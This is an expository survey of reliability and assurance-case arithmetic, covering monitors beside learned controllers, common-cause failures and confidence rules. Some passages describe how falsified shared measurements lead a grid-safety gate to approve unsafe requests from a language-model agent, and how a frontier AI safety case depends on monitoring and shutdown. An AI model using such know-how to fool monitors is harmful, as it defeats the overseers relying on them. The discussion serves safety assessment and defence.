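All the calculations so far assume that the system in use is the one that was tested, but learned components change often. Regulators have long accepted arguments that a new product is no worse than an old one. For example, American rules for medical devices allow simplified approval of a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much confidence such an argument justifies.

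Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the chance that it fails on the next demand could be as high as 11%. After 1,000 clean tests, this upper bound falls to 1.04 in 1,000, but further clean tests never bring it below 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being perfect, 10,000 clean tests lower the bound to 3.7 in 100,000. As before, belief in perfection helps because it allows the assessor to expect a pfd lower than the 1 in 1,000 claimed for the old system.

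Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing the old system's full distribution as the prior for a new system is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the worst-case chance of failure after 100,000 tests without a failure is 2.6 in 100,000, whereas reusing the old distribution gives about 0.9 in 100,000. In the worst case, the developers turned a very bad system, which tests would have exposed quickly, into a mediocre one that takes much longer to expose.

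Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to a new version of a self-driving car, or to the same car in a new city. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it has to drive 19 million miles, and if the assessor is 80% confident, 170 million.

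The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed to assess the old version from scratch, because that assessment started from a 90% belief that the old version met the engineering goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. If there is direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, the assessor should also state a belief that it does.

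More clean miles by the old version can even increase the number of clean miles that the new version needs. An extremely good record suggests that the old version is nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect version is easy to make worse. In the worst case, the small doubt about the update therefore grows as the old version adds clean miles.

Some people look instead at the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider this useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less attentive as the car improves. A falling trend also does not show that the latest update, which is the version on the road, is an improvement.

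The same caution applies when software fails a test and the developers fix the fault. Salako and Muhammad cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than discarding all earlier results and starting again. Under the uniform prior, starting again requires 4,602 clean tests after the repair. Keeping the failure requires 9,229 tests in total, so if the failure came at the thousandth test, the repaired software has to pass 8,229 more.

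## Putting a proved monitor beside a learned component

Suppose the carmaker replaces the braking car's proved controller with a neural network that drives more smoothly but nobody can prove safe. The carmaker can keep the old controller as a monitor, a simple component that checks a complex one and forces a safe state when necessary. The network drives, and the monitor brakes fully whenever the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 28.5 metres. The car then hits the obstacle only if both fail to brake in time.

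Sizewell B has a similar design. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and a much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby call the two components channels. Aircraft guidelines also suggest that a system needing the highest level of assurance can combine a main channel built to a lower level with a monitor built to the highest level.

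### Hard demands defeat both channels

If the network and the monitor each fail on one braking event in 1,000, they will both fail on one in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers can't assume independence, because some situations are hard for any program.

Suppose 1% of braking events are hard, the network and the monitor each fail on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Even if they fail independently on each hard event, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 event in 10,000, a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their pfds. When the network fails, the event must be a hard one, so the monitor's chance of failing rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

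In general, let θ(x) be the chance that a program written for a channel fails on demand x. Then

system pfd = pfd of A × pfd of B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby point out that engineers typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

### A channel that may be perfect

Their solution is to estimate the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would ever fail, rather than how often it fails. Let A be the complex channel, with pfd p_A, and B the simple one, with probability of imperfection p_B. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

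| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| P(system fails) = P(system fails, A fails, B imperfect) | The system cannot fail if A works or if B is perfect, so only this case remains |
| ≤ P(A fails, B imperfect) | In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does |
| = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B | Definition of conditional probability |
| = p_A × p_B | If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand |

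The last step requires that A failing on a demand be independent of B being imperfect. Whether A fails depends on which demand arrives, while whether B is perfect was settled when its developers finished it and is the same for every demand. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) compare this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds all the demands the system could meet, and the other holds all the programs that B's development process could have produced. The two draws are independent, whereas the failures of two channels both depend on the same draw from the first urn.

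The hard demands no longer matter because the second step already assumes that an imperfect B never prevents a failure, even if B would fail on only one demand in a million.

The assessor cannot replace "B is perfect" with "B has a valid proof" in the first step, because the specification may be wrong. The assessor has to include that doubt in p_B, along with the other doubts that determine a probability of perfection.

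If the network fails on 1 braking event in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing the whole car would take about 460,000 tests without a failure. As with the encoded leave rules, though, the figure is an average. The monitor is probably perfect, but there is a 1% chance that it isn't, in which case every car with it could fail on up to 1 braking event in 1,000.

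### Doubt about the two numbers

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be connected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the braking requirements. If they did, p_A is 1 in 100 and p_B is 1 in 10; if they didn't, both are negligible. The averages are again 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000, ten times the product of the averages.

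Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a connection is a possible cause common to both channels, such as misunderstood requirements. They assign this a probability C and assume that the system then always fails:

system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates when there is no common cause. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, borrowing from the limits that British assessors place on claims about any system. In the example, this doubles the bound to 2 in 100,000. If P_A and P_B both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

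C is hard to justify, so *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) requires only separate beliefs about each channel. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100, can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 10 million. If both claims are true, the product bound gives that figure, and the chance that at least one is false is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

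The same beliefs give a very poor bound, about 5%, on the chance that the next demand fails. In the worst case, both doubts are justified, A always fails, and B gives no protection. The assessor can avoid this by ruling out extreme values. In an example from the 2012 version of the paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo suppose the assessor is also certain that p_A is below 1 in 1,000 and p_B is below 1 in 10. They report a bound of 1 in 100,000, but one term in their arithmetic is too large, and their formula gives about 5 in a million.

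Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection. They call B quasi-perfect if its pfd is at most some small value ε. With p_B now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect,

system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which leaves a 99% chance of no failure. That is adequate for B alone, but combined with the earlier figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, it gives a bound of 1.1 in 10,000, almost all of it from ε. The assessor needs a much smaller ε to benefit from multiplying those two figures.

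The advantage of quasi-perfection is that clean tests can support it. Under a worst-case prior they hardly raise confidence in perfection, because they can't rule out a tiny pfd, but here a tiny pfd is good enough. In one set of examples, ε is 1 in a million, A's pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, and the bounds on the system's pfd hold with at least 85% confidence:

| Clean tests of B | System bound if B starts with at least a 22% chance of perfection | System bound if B starts with at least a 90% chance |
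|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 in a million | 10.9 in a million |
| 1,000 | 77 in a million | 5.7 in a million |
| 100,000 | 74 in a million | 3.5 in a million |
| 10 million | 1.0 in a million | 1.0 in a million |

The 22% is loosely based on an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 6 of 27 versions of a program had no failures in extensive testing. With that weak starting belief, even 100,000 clean tests make little difference, but with a starting belief of 90%, the first thousand clean tests nearly halve the bound.

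### Learning from a failure of one channel

The worst-case assumption about B causes a problem when A fails in testing, as a learned component will. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, considers an assessor who builds the assumption into a prior and updates that prior after each test. If the network fails to brake and the monitor stops the car, the assessor concludes that the monitor is perfect, because under the assumption an imperfect one would have failed too. In Popov's example, a single failure of A in 5,000 tests raises confidence in B's perfection from 50% to 100%.

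That conclusion is wrong, because even a faulty monitor can work on one occasion. The assumption is pessimistic when used to predict the next demand, but it makes the assessor too optimistic when used to learn from this one. The product bound still holds for given values of p_A and p_B, but the assessor has to estimate p_B from evidence about the monitor other than the occasions when it made up for the network's failures.

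A failure of B alone has the opposite effect, because it disproves B's perfection, and under the bound the pair is then no better than A. If the network still stopped the car, an assessor who records only whether the whole system failed will miss this and count the test as a success. Popov shows that confidence in the system then rises after a test that should have ended any argument relying on B's perfection. Testers therefore need to log each channel's result separately.

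### When the monitor brakes needlessly

A monitor that can stop the car can also do so unnecessarily, for example on an empty motorway. The product bound does not cover such false alarms, and the network can't prevent them, because either channel can force braking by itself.

False alarms also have far more opportunities to occur. Suppose the car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours and the network fails on one such event in 1,000, so the monitor is needed once in a million hours. If the monitor checks the distance 30 times a second, it makes 108,000 checks an hour. An imperfect monitor that brakes needlessly on one check in a million would do so about every nine hours. With a 1% chance that the monitor has this fault, the expected rate is one needless stop in about 930 hours, or more than a thousand for every time the monitor is needed.

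Littlewood and Rushby combine both kinds of failure in one formula:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F₂ × P₂)

Here c₁ is the cost of a missed danger and c₂ the cost of a false alarm. F_A is the rate at which the complex channel fails, and F₂ is the rate of false alarms from an imperfect monitor. P₁ is the chance that the monitor is imperfect at catching dangers, and P₂ is the chance that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of failures caused by parts the two channels share.

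They consider a P₁ of 1 in 1,000 enough to reduce the first risk substantially. If false alarms are dangerous, P₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that F₂ is small. A fault that stops the car every nine hours would show up within days of test driving, so tests can provide much of the evidence about F₂.

A perfect monitor can still raise a harmful alarm if engineers chose the wrong property to monitor. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset part of the electronics because the data showed the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, which the designers had considered implausible. The aircraft was rolling that fast, and the monitor worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby argue that how well a property indicates danger varies from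 one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure it as a failure rate instead of describing it in terms of "perfection".

Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty. The computers that moved fuel between tanks were faulty. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning and probably few false ones.

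### One camera for both channels

The car's monitor has a more basic weakness if it gets its distance estimates from the same camera system as the network. When low sun makes that system overestimate the distance, the monitor and the network both brake too late, even if the monitor's code is perfect.

Let S be the chance that an error in the shared estimate defeats both channels on a braking event. Either such an error occurs, or it doesn't and the earlier argument applies to the remaining failures. So

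system pfd ≤ S + p_A × p_B

where p_A and p_B now leave out failures caused by the shared estimate. This S plays the same role as M₁, but per demand instead of per hour. Tests of the camera system can provide a bound on it. Take an invented value of 1 in 10,000, with the earlier 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100:

| Design | Bound on the system's pfd |
|---|---|
| Network without a monitor | 11 in 10,000 |
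| Network with the monitor | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with a monitor that is certainly perfect | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| The same, with a network that fails a tenth as often | 1.01 in 10,000 |
| The same, with half as many shared errors | 0.6 in 10,000 |

The monitor is still worth having because it makes the car about ten times safer, though the product bound alone would have put the improvement at a hundred times. S is ten times the product, so neither a better proof nor a better network changes the bound much.

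The leave chatbot has the same problem if the company adds a verified checker for its solver's certificates. The checker can catch a solver bug but not a mistranslation, because both programs read the same translated facts. With 1% of requests mistranslated, S is 1%.

### Giving the monitor its own sensor

The carmaker could connect the monitor to a radar instead. This removes the shared camera error, but the monitor as a whole can no longer be perfect, because any radar sometimes fails. The system now fails if the network fails and either the monitor's code is imperfect or the radar is wrong:

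system pfd ≤ p_A × p_B + P(network and radar both fail)

The problem of hard demands arises again in the last term. Heavy spray can affect both camera and radar. If each fails on 1 braking event in 1,000, both fail together on 1 in a million when the failures are independent, but on 1 in 1,000 when they always coincide.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from the assessor's probability that the dependence is "not worse than independence". That probability has to be high. At 90%, with complete overlap otherwise, the term is 0.9 × 1 in a million + 0.1 × 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 10,000, which is no better than sharing the camera. The carmaker would do better to drive with both sensors in spray, fog and low sun and count how often they fail together.

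Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured the value of separate evidence in a simulated electricity grid. An operator, or a language-model agent acting for one, asks to let solar installations export more power. A gate uses a physical model of the grid to predict whether the voltage will stay within its limits. The agent and the gate normally rely on the same measurements and records. When an attacker had falsified some of the shared measurements, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests.

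Xia's alternative gate also reads separate electricity meters near the affected equipment. It adds the request's expected voltage rise to the measured voltage and compares the sum with the limit. This gate approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but rejected 22% of the safe ones. All the rejected safe requests were within 1% of the limit, and Xia had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so the false alarm rate in ordinary use should be lower.

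A separate sensor loses much of its value if engineers blend its readings into the estimate that the monitor is supposed to check. Xia tested this by feeding the same meter readings into the shared estimate of the grid's state. With both gates adjusted to reject the same number of safe requests, the gate that relied on this estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the gate that checked the readings separately approved 8%. Attacks designed specifically against each gate raised these rates to 78% and 20%.

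Shared data can also be wrong by accident. Xia cites an earlier gate that released no unsafe actions in its original tests, but those tests showed only that it followed its own rule. When its records overstated line capacity by 20%, its acceptance of unsafe actions rose to 30%.

### Monitors that check a certificate

A monitor can check a certificate instead of working out the right action itself. The certificate here is a mathematical function that comes with a learned controller and shows that the controller is keeping the system safe. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers functions that assign a number to each state of the system. The number must stay within set limits in certain regions, and its expected value must fall as the system runs.

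Checking the limits is easy and causes no false alarms. The expected fall is harder to check, because a single rise may be due to chance. The monitor therefore has a guaranteed ceiling on the chance of a false alarm across all its checks. A ceiling for each check would be much weaker, as in the example of the car that brakes needlessly every nine hours. The monitor has no matching guarantee of catching real violations, and the researchers measure how well it catches them by experiment. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the false-alarm guarantee helps with the second term but not the first.

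Such a monitor also needs to know the system's state, which sensors measure imperfectly. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) points out that most tools for monitoring streams of sensor data don't account for this uncertainty and may give verdicts with "false confidence". If engineers treated the car's distance estimate as exact, they would set the threshold at 27 metres, and the car could start braking only 25.5 metres from the obstacle and stop half a metre short of it.

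Some tools replace each reading with a range, but this can make the monitor too cautious. If two successive distance estimates can each be wrong by up to 1.5 metres, the change between them could be wrong by up to 3 metres. But when the camera makes the same error both times, the errors cancel and the change is exact. RLola, which the paper builds on, models sensor uncertainty and has formally verified compilers. Engineers still have to support the assumed size of the sensor error with data.

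The readings also have to be recent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information among the ways monitors fail, along with incomplete coverage, wrong thresholds and too many alerts. It recommends that engineers set a response deadline for each alarm. At 20 metres per second, a reading that is half a second old makes the obstacle seem 10 metres farther away than it is. The monitor then starts braking at 18.5 metres instead of 28.5, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second.

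## Carrying confidence through a whole assurance case

An assurance case for the braking car would include claims about the network, the monitor, the sensors, the brakes and the list of hazards, each with its own evidence. Someone then has to work out how much confidence these claims and their evidence justify in the top-level claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give rules for doing this in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building assurance cases. They wrote the rules for a US defence research agency (DARPA) programme on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning.

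### Claims, subclaims and sideclaims

An argument in Assurance 2.0 is a tree. Each step supports a parent claim with one or more subclaims. It may also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. One step for the leave chatbot might be:

| Part of the step | Content |
|---|---|
| Parent claim | Given true facts, the solver's verdicts are what the handbook requires |
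| Subclaim | Given those facts, the verdicts follow from the encoded rules |
| Sideclaim | The encoded rules are faithful to the handbook |

A sideclaim is logically another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby list it separately because sideclaims are often the main source of doubt. Here the proof supports the subclaim but not the sideclaim.

Evidence enters at the bottom of the tree as two claims. The first states the measured result, such as "claimcheck accepted this rule", and the second states what that result means, such as "this rule is faithful". The assessor has to estimate the probability of the second claim given the first. For one rule in the Lean example, Bayes' theorem gave a probability of 98.5%.

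For a step with a single subclaim,

confidence in parent = k × confidence in subclaim × confidence in sideclaim

where k is the strength of the inference and equals 1 if the subclaim and sideclaim together guarantee the parent. The formula assumes that confidence in the subclaim does not depend on the sideclaim. With the earlier doubts of 0.5% about the solver and 2% about the encoded rules, the step above gives 0.995 × 0.98 = 97.5%.

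### Soundness before numbers

Assessors do this arithmetic only after the argument has passed two examinations. First, they check that the subclaims and sideclaim of every step entail the parent claim, and that the evidence is good enough to accept each claim as true. Second, they look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or step might be wrong, and either answer each one or show that it is too minor to matter. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the standard that no credible new information would change the decision.

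They require subclaims to entail the parent claim because subclaims that merely suggest it leave a gap, which may hide a safety flaw. Suppose the company argues that its chatbot is reliable because no employee has complained. The argument omits the claim that employees would notice a wrong answer, and multiplying probabilities does not fix that omission.

Once an argument is sound, numbers can show which of the accepted claims are weakest and where more evidence would help most. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can also do harm. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. But words can mislead too, as when the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways.

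### Seven ways to combine three numbers

Suppose a parent claim has three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Write c for each confidence and d for each doubt.

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if that is negative | The parent needs every subclaim; any dependence | 0.55 |
| Multiply the confidences | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | The parent needs every subclaim; they are independent | 0.612 |
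| Chain | c₁ × P(second, given first) × P(third, given both) | The parent needs every subclaim; each builds on the ones before | 0.761, with conditional values of 0.89 and 0.95 |
| Average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | Each subclaim covers a separate, equally important part | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Each subclaim covers a separate part, here with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.865 |
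| Take the highest | the largest c | Each subclaim supports the whole parent; they may overlap completely | 0.9 |
| Multiply the doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Each subclaim supports the whole parent; the doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The first rule is the sum bound again, and the weighted average has the same form as ScenicProver's weak merge of two contracts.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend only the first two rules. They no longer recommend these for general use because the calculated confidence falls at every level of the tree, almost regardless of how the argument works. They now treat a subclaim as removing concerns, which are possible situations in which the parent claim would be false. A proof may remove some concerns and tests may remove others, so confidence can rise from the subclaims to the parent claim.

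To choose a rule, an assessor can ask what happens to the parent if one subclaim is false. If the parent loses its support, one of the first three rules applies. If another subclaim still supports the parent, one of the last two applies. The averages suit subclaims about different conditions, such as rain and dry weather, when only one condition holds at a time.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use the weighted average for hazards, which is harder to justify. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, a sensible estimate of how much of the risk the engineers have dealt with. But if the parent claim is that they have dealt with every hazard, all three subclaims must be true, and the chance of that is at most 80%, the lowest of the three confidences. The doubts add up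 to 35%, so the chance is at least 65%.

### Two legs for the leave rules

The proof and the faithfulness review gave the company 97.5% confidence in its leave rules. Suppose the rules also gave the right answers to test questions that the personnel department had answered separately, and that this second leg alone would justify 90% confidence. Each leg supports the whole claim, so the doubts multiply to 2.5% × 10% = 0.25%, which leaves 99.75% confidence.

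This step needs its own sideclaim that the two legs are diverse enough to count as independent. If the company is 90% confident of that, the rule for sideclaims gives 0.9 × 99.75% = 89.8%. The result can't exceed the confidence that the legs are diverse, however strong each leg is. In a similar example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing justifies 95% confidence and an automatic analysis of the code justifies 90%. Together they would justify 99.5%, but 90% confidence in their diversity reduces this to 89.5%.

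In both examples the result is lower than the confidence from either leg alone. The company would apparently do better to delete the tests from its case. In Littlewood and Wright's model, good evidence can lower confidence because of what it reveals about the specification, but here the fall comes only from the arithmetic. Multiplying by the sideclaim gives the parent no credit at all when the sideclaim is false. That is right for faithfulness, because a proof about the wrong rules is no evidence about the handbook. If the legs turn out to overlap, however, the company loses only the benefit of combining them. It can then take the higher of the two confidences:

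0.9 × 99.75% + 0.1 × 97.5% = 99.5%

This assumes that each leg is as strong when they overlap as when they don't.

The position of the faithfulness sideclaim in the tree also affects the result. Above, it belongs to the proof leg because the test answers came from the personnel department. If one language model wrote both the rules and the expected answers, a misreading would defeat both legs, so faithfulness would have to be a sideclaim of the step that joins them. The legs' combined confidence is then 1 − 0.5% × 10% = 99.95%, and multiplying by the 98% confidence in faithfulness leaves 97.95%. The doubt is about eight times as large as when the answers came from the personnel department, although every individual confidence is the same.

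### A safety case for a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, includes the claim that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. Bloomfield and Rushby rework the calculation. The claim has three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 81% |
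| The system goes offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 56% |

The doubts add up to 115%, so the first rule guarantees nothing. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. At the time of Barrett and colleagues' study, Assurance 2.0 had only these two rules, and the product seemed to be an approximation that assumed independence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each subclaim already assumes the previous one, since nobody can update a safety case in response to an attack they have not detected. The three figures are therefore the terms of the chain rule, and their product is exact, but only if the people who estimated the 81% and 56% assumed the earlier steps had succeeded.

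Averaging the steps would incorrectly put overall confidence at 62%, and multiplying the doubts would incorrectly put it at 96%. Under the chain rule, raising confidence in detection to 90% would bring the total only to 41%, and reaching 95% overall would require about 98.3% at each step.

Part of the problem is the word "all" in the first subclaim, which makes the subclaim false even if the monitor catches nineteen attacks in twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a claim to include a probability, so the developer could instead claim that monitoring detects at least 95% of novel attacks within a day. The developer might be able to justify much more confidence in that claim, but the top claim would then have to allow for the attacks that monitoring misses.

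### When the subclaims depend on each other

The dependence between a specification, an oracle and a test result is too complicated for these rules. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for such steps, like the one Littlewood and Wright used for tests and proofs.

In their example, the specification is 99% likely to be correct. The system is 99% likely to be correct if the specification is correct, and 50% likely if the specification is wrong. A wrong specification nearly always produces a wrong oracle. If the system passes its tests, confidence that it is correct is 99.49%.

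They then add a step before testing, which is to check whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal whether it states the real requirements. A correct specification gets a high testability rating 95% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If testers go ahead only after a high rating, confidence after passing the tests rises from 99.49% to 99.85%.

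The check works mainly by screening out wrong specifications, reducing their share from 1% to about 0.2%. Without the check, more than four fifths of the incorrect systems that pass their tests have a wrong specification, usually with a matching error in the oracle. The check lowers an incorrect system's chance of passing from 33% to 13%.

The published results do not quite match their inputs. One table lists a 30% chance that a wrong oracle passes an incorrect system, but the published confidence figures of 99.49% and 99.85% require a chance of about 86%. With 30%, confidence instead rises from 99.79% to 99.91%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe their probabilities as "plucked from the air" and give more importance to the relationships between them, which still hold after the correction.

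They also draw the example as an ordinary tree, with confidences of 99% in the specification, 92% in the oracle and 97% in the test result, and average them to get 96%. Averaging treats the three as covering separate parts of the risk, but a wrong specification can make the system wrong whatever the test results. Adding the three doubts (1%, 8% and 3%) would give a confidence of only 88%.

### Twenty-one hazards and one bad proof

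In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier methods. When they slightly altered the inventors' examples, nine of the methods gave implausible results.

One of these methods, by Ayoub and colleagues, rates the evidence for each claim as sufficient, insufficient or uncertain, in proportions that add up to 1. Graydon and Holloway imagine a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification shows that the engineers have eliminated 20 of them, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. The evidence for the last hazard comes from tests and a fault analysis, and has a sufficiency of 0.815. The method averages the 21 figures to get a sufficiency of 0.801 for the claim that the engineers have dealt with every hazard.

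Suppose somebody entered the premises of one proof wrongly, so that it does not show what it should. Its sufficiency drops to 0.05, but the average drops only to 0.765, and the method still accepts the argument. An assessor who looked only at the top figure would approve a system with no valid evidence about one of its hazards.

The result also depends on how the engineers count hazards. If they describe the first nineteen as one, the reported figure falls to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence stay the same. Graydon and Holloway seem to have divided by 21 there instead of 3. Equal weights give 0.555, which is still a large change for a relabelling.

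Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, lower overall confidence only slightly when one subclaim among many is poor. They reply that in Assurance 2.0, a claim that rests on a faulty proof can't be accepted as true. The argument is therefore unsound and has to be repaired before anyone averages confidence across its subclaims.

This answers the example because the assessor there knows the proof is faulty. It works less well for a claim that assessors accept with some hesitation. If they have 99% confidence in twenty hazard claims and 80% in one more, the argument may pass the logical check, and the average confidence is 98%. But the doubts add up to 40%, which guarantees only 60% confidence overall. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also calculating the sum of the doubts and the product of the confidences, to flag arguments that need a closer look.

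The average was misleading even before the proof failed. If each figure of about 0.8 were an independent probability that one hazard is gone, the chance that all 21 are gone would be below 1%. Graydon and Holloway also object to the opposite effect, in a method that turns small doubts about twenty hazards into almost no confidence in the system. That result may be more reasonable than it looks, because twenty independent claims at 95% have only a 36% chance of all being true. If the claims all depend on the same prover and are either all true or all false, the chance is 95%. The assessor has to find out whether the claims are closer to independent or to fully dependent.

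Sideclaims also give better results on another of the counterexamples. One method based on Bayesian networks gave 90.0% confidence in a system's safety when confidence that the hazard list was complete was 99.9%, and still gave 86.4% when confidence in completeness was only 0.1%. With completeness as a sideclaim, the two results are 89.9% and 0.09%.

Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that hardly anyone has tested whether these methods give trustworthy answers, and they found only two attempts. In one, 31 students judged simple arguments, and their judgments differed from the method's results by about one step on a verbal scale, but the researchers had used the same data to tune the method. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a method would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway want tests of whether different people get similar results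 from the same argument, and whether low confidence goes with more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples, but they support their own approach with worked examples rather than experiments of this kind.

### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

Ayoub and colleagues' method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some probability uncommitted. Suppose an assessor looking at a blurred picture of a traffic light gives 60% to red, 30% to "red or yellow" and 10% to green. Belief in red is 60%. Its plausibility, which counts everything that does not contradict red, is 90%. With ordinary probabilities, the assessor would have to divide the 30% between red and yellow without any evidence for the split. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory may suit judging evidence, but that it fits the logical steps above the evidence poorly. They also note that researchers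 have proposed many competing rules for combining such beliefs.

A related calculus, subjective logic, forms the basis of a method by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. It describes confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. After r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, they are usually

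belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A claim that nobody has tested has a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. A claim with 50 observations for it and 50 against has a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of 0.02. A single probability might be 50% for both claims, even though the first needs evidence and the second is probably false as stated.

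Each link in the tree also needs two opinions about its conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. Herd and colleagues work through an argument about two hazards, giving every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, and the other 0.14 is uncertainty from the links. With more realistic evidence, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Most of the shortfall is therefore missing support rather than evidence against the claim, so collecting more support could help.

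When a parent claim needs every subclaim to be true, subjective logic assigns the parent at least as much disbelief as any one subclaim. If disbelief in one hazard claim is 0.9, disbelief in the parent is at least 0.9. But small doubts accumulate. Combining 21 independent claims, each with a disbelief of 0.1, gives a disbelief of 0.89.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their operators require independent evidence, and that engineers often break this condition, for instance by calculating several measures from one dataset. Experts also have to supply more opinions as the argument grows. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners' main concerns about quantitative methods were the extra effort and too little guidance.

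### One score or several

Subjective logic separates ignorance from disbelief, but it still represents a proof and a series of tests as the same kind of triple. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues argued against merging proof and statistics into one confidence score. They want to keep the different kinds of evidence distinguishable because they support different decisions. Proofs establish which conditions must keep holding while a system runs, and tests show where it fails in practice and therefore when a monitor should step in. If engineers chose the monitor's threshold from test data, proving the monitor correct does not make that threshold a guarantee.

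Separate figures also help developers see which work to repeat when part of a system changes. ScenicProver's tree of evidence helps in the same way when a carmaker installs a different camera. A company that had recorded only "97%" for its chatbot would not know what to redo after issuing a new handbook.

A single confidence figure also leaves out how bad it would be to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a correction:

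overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

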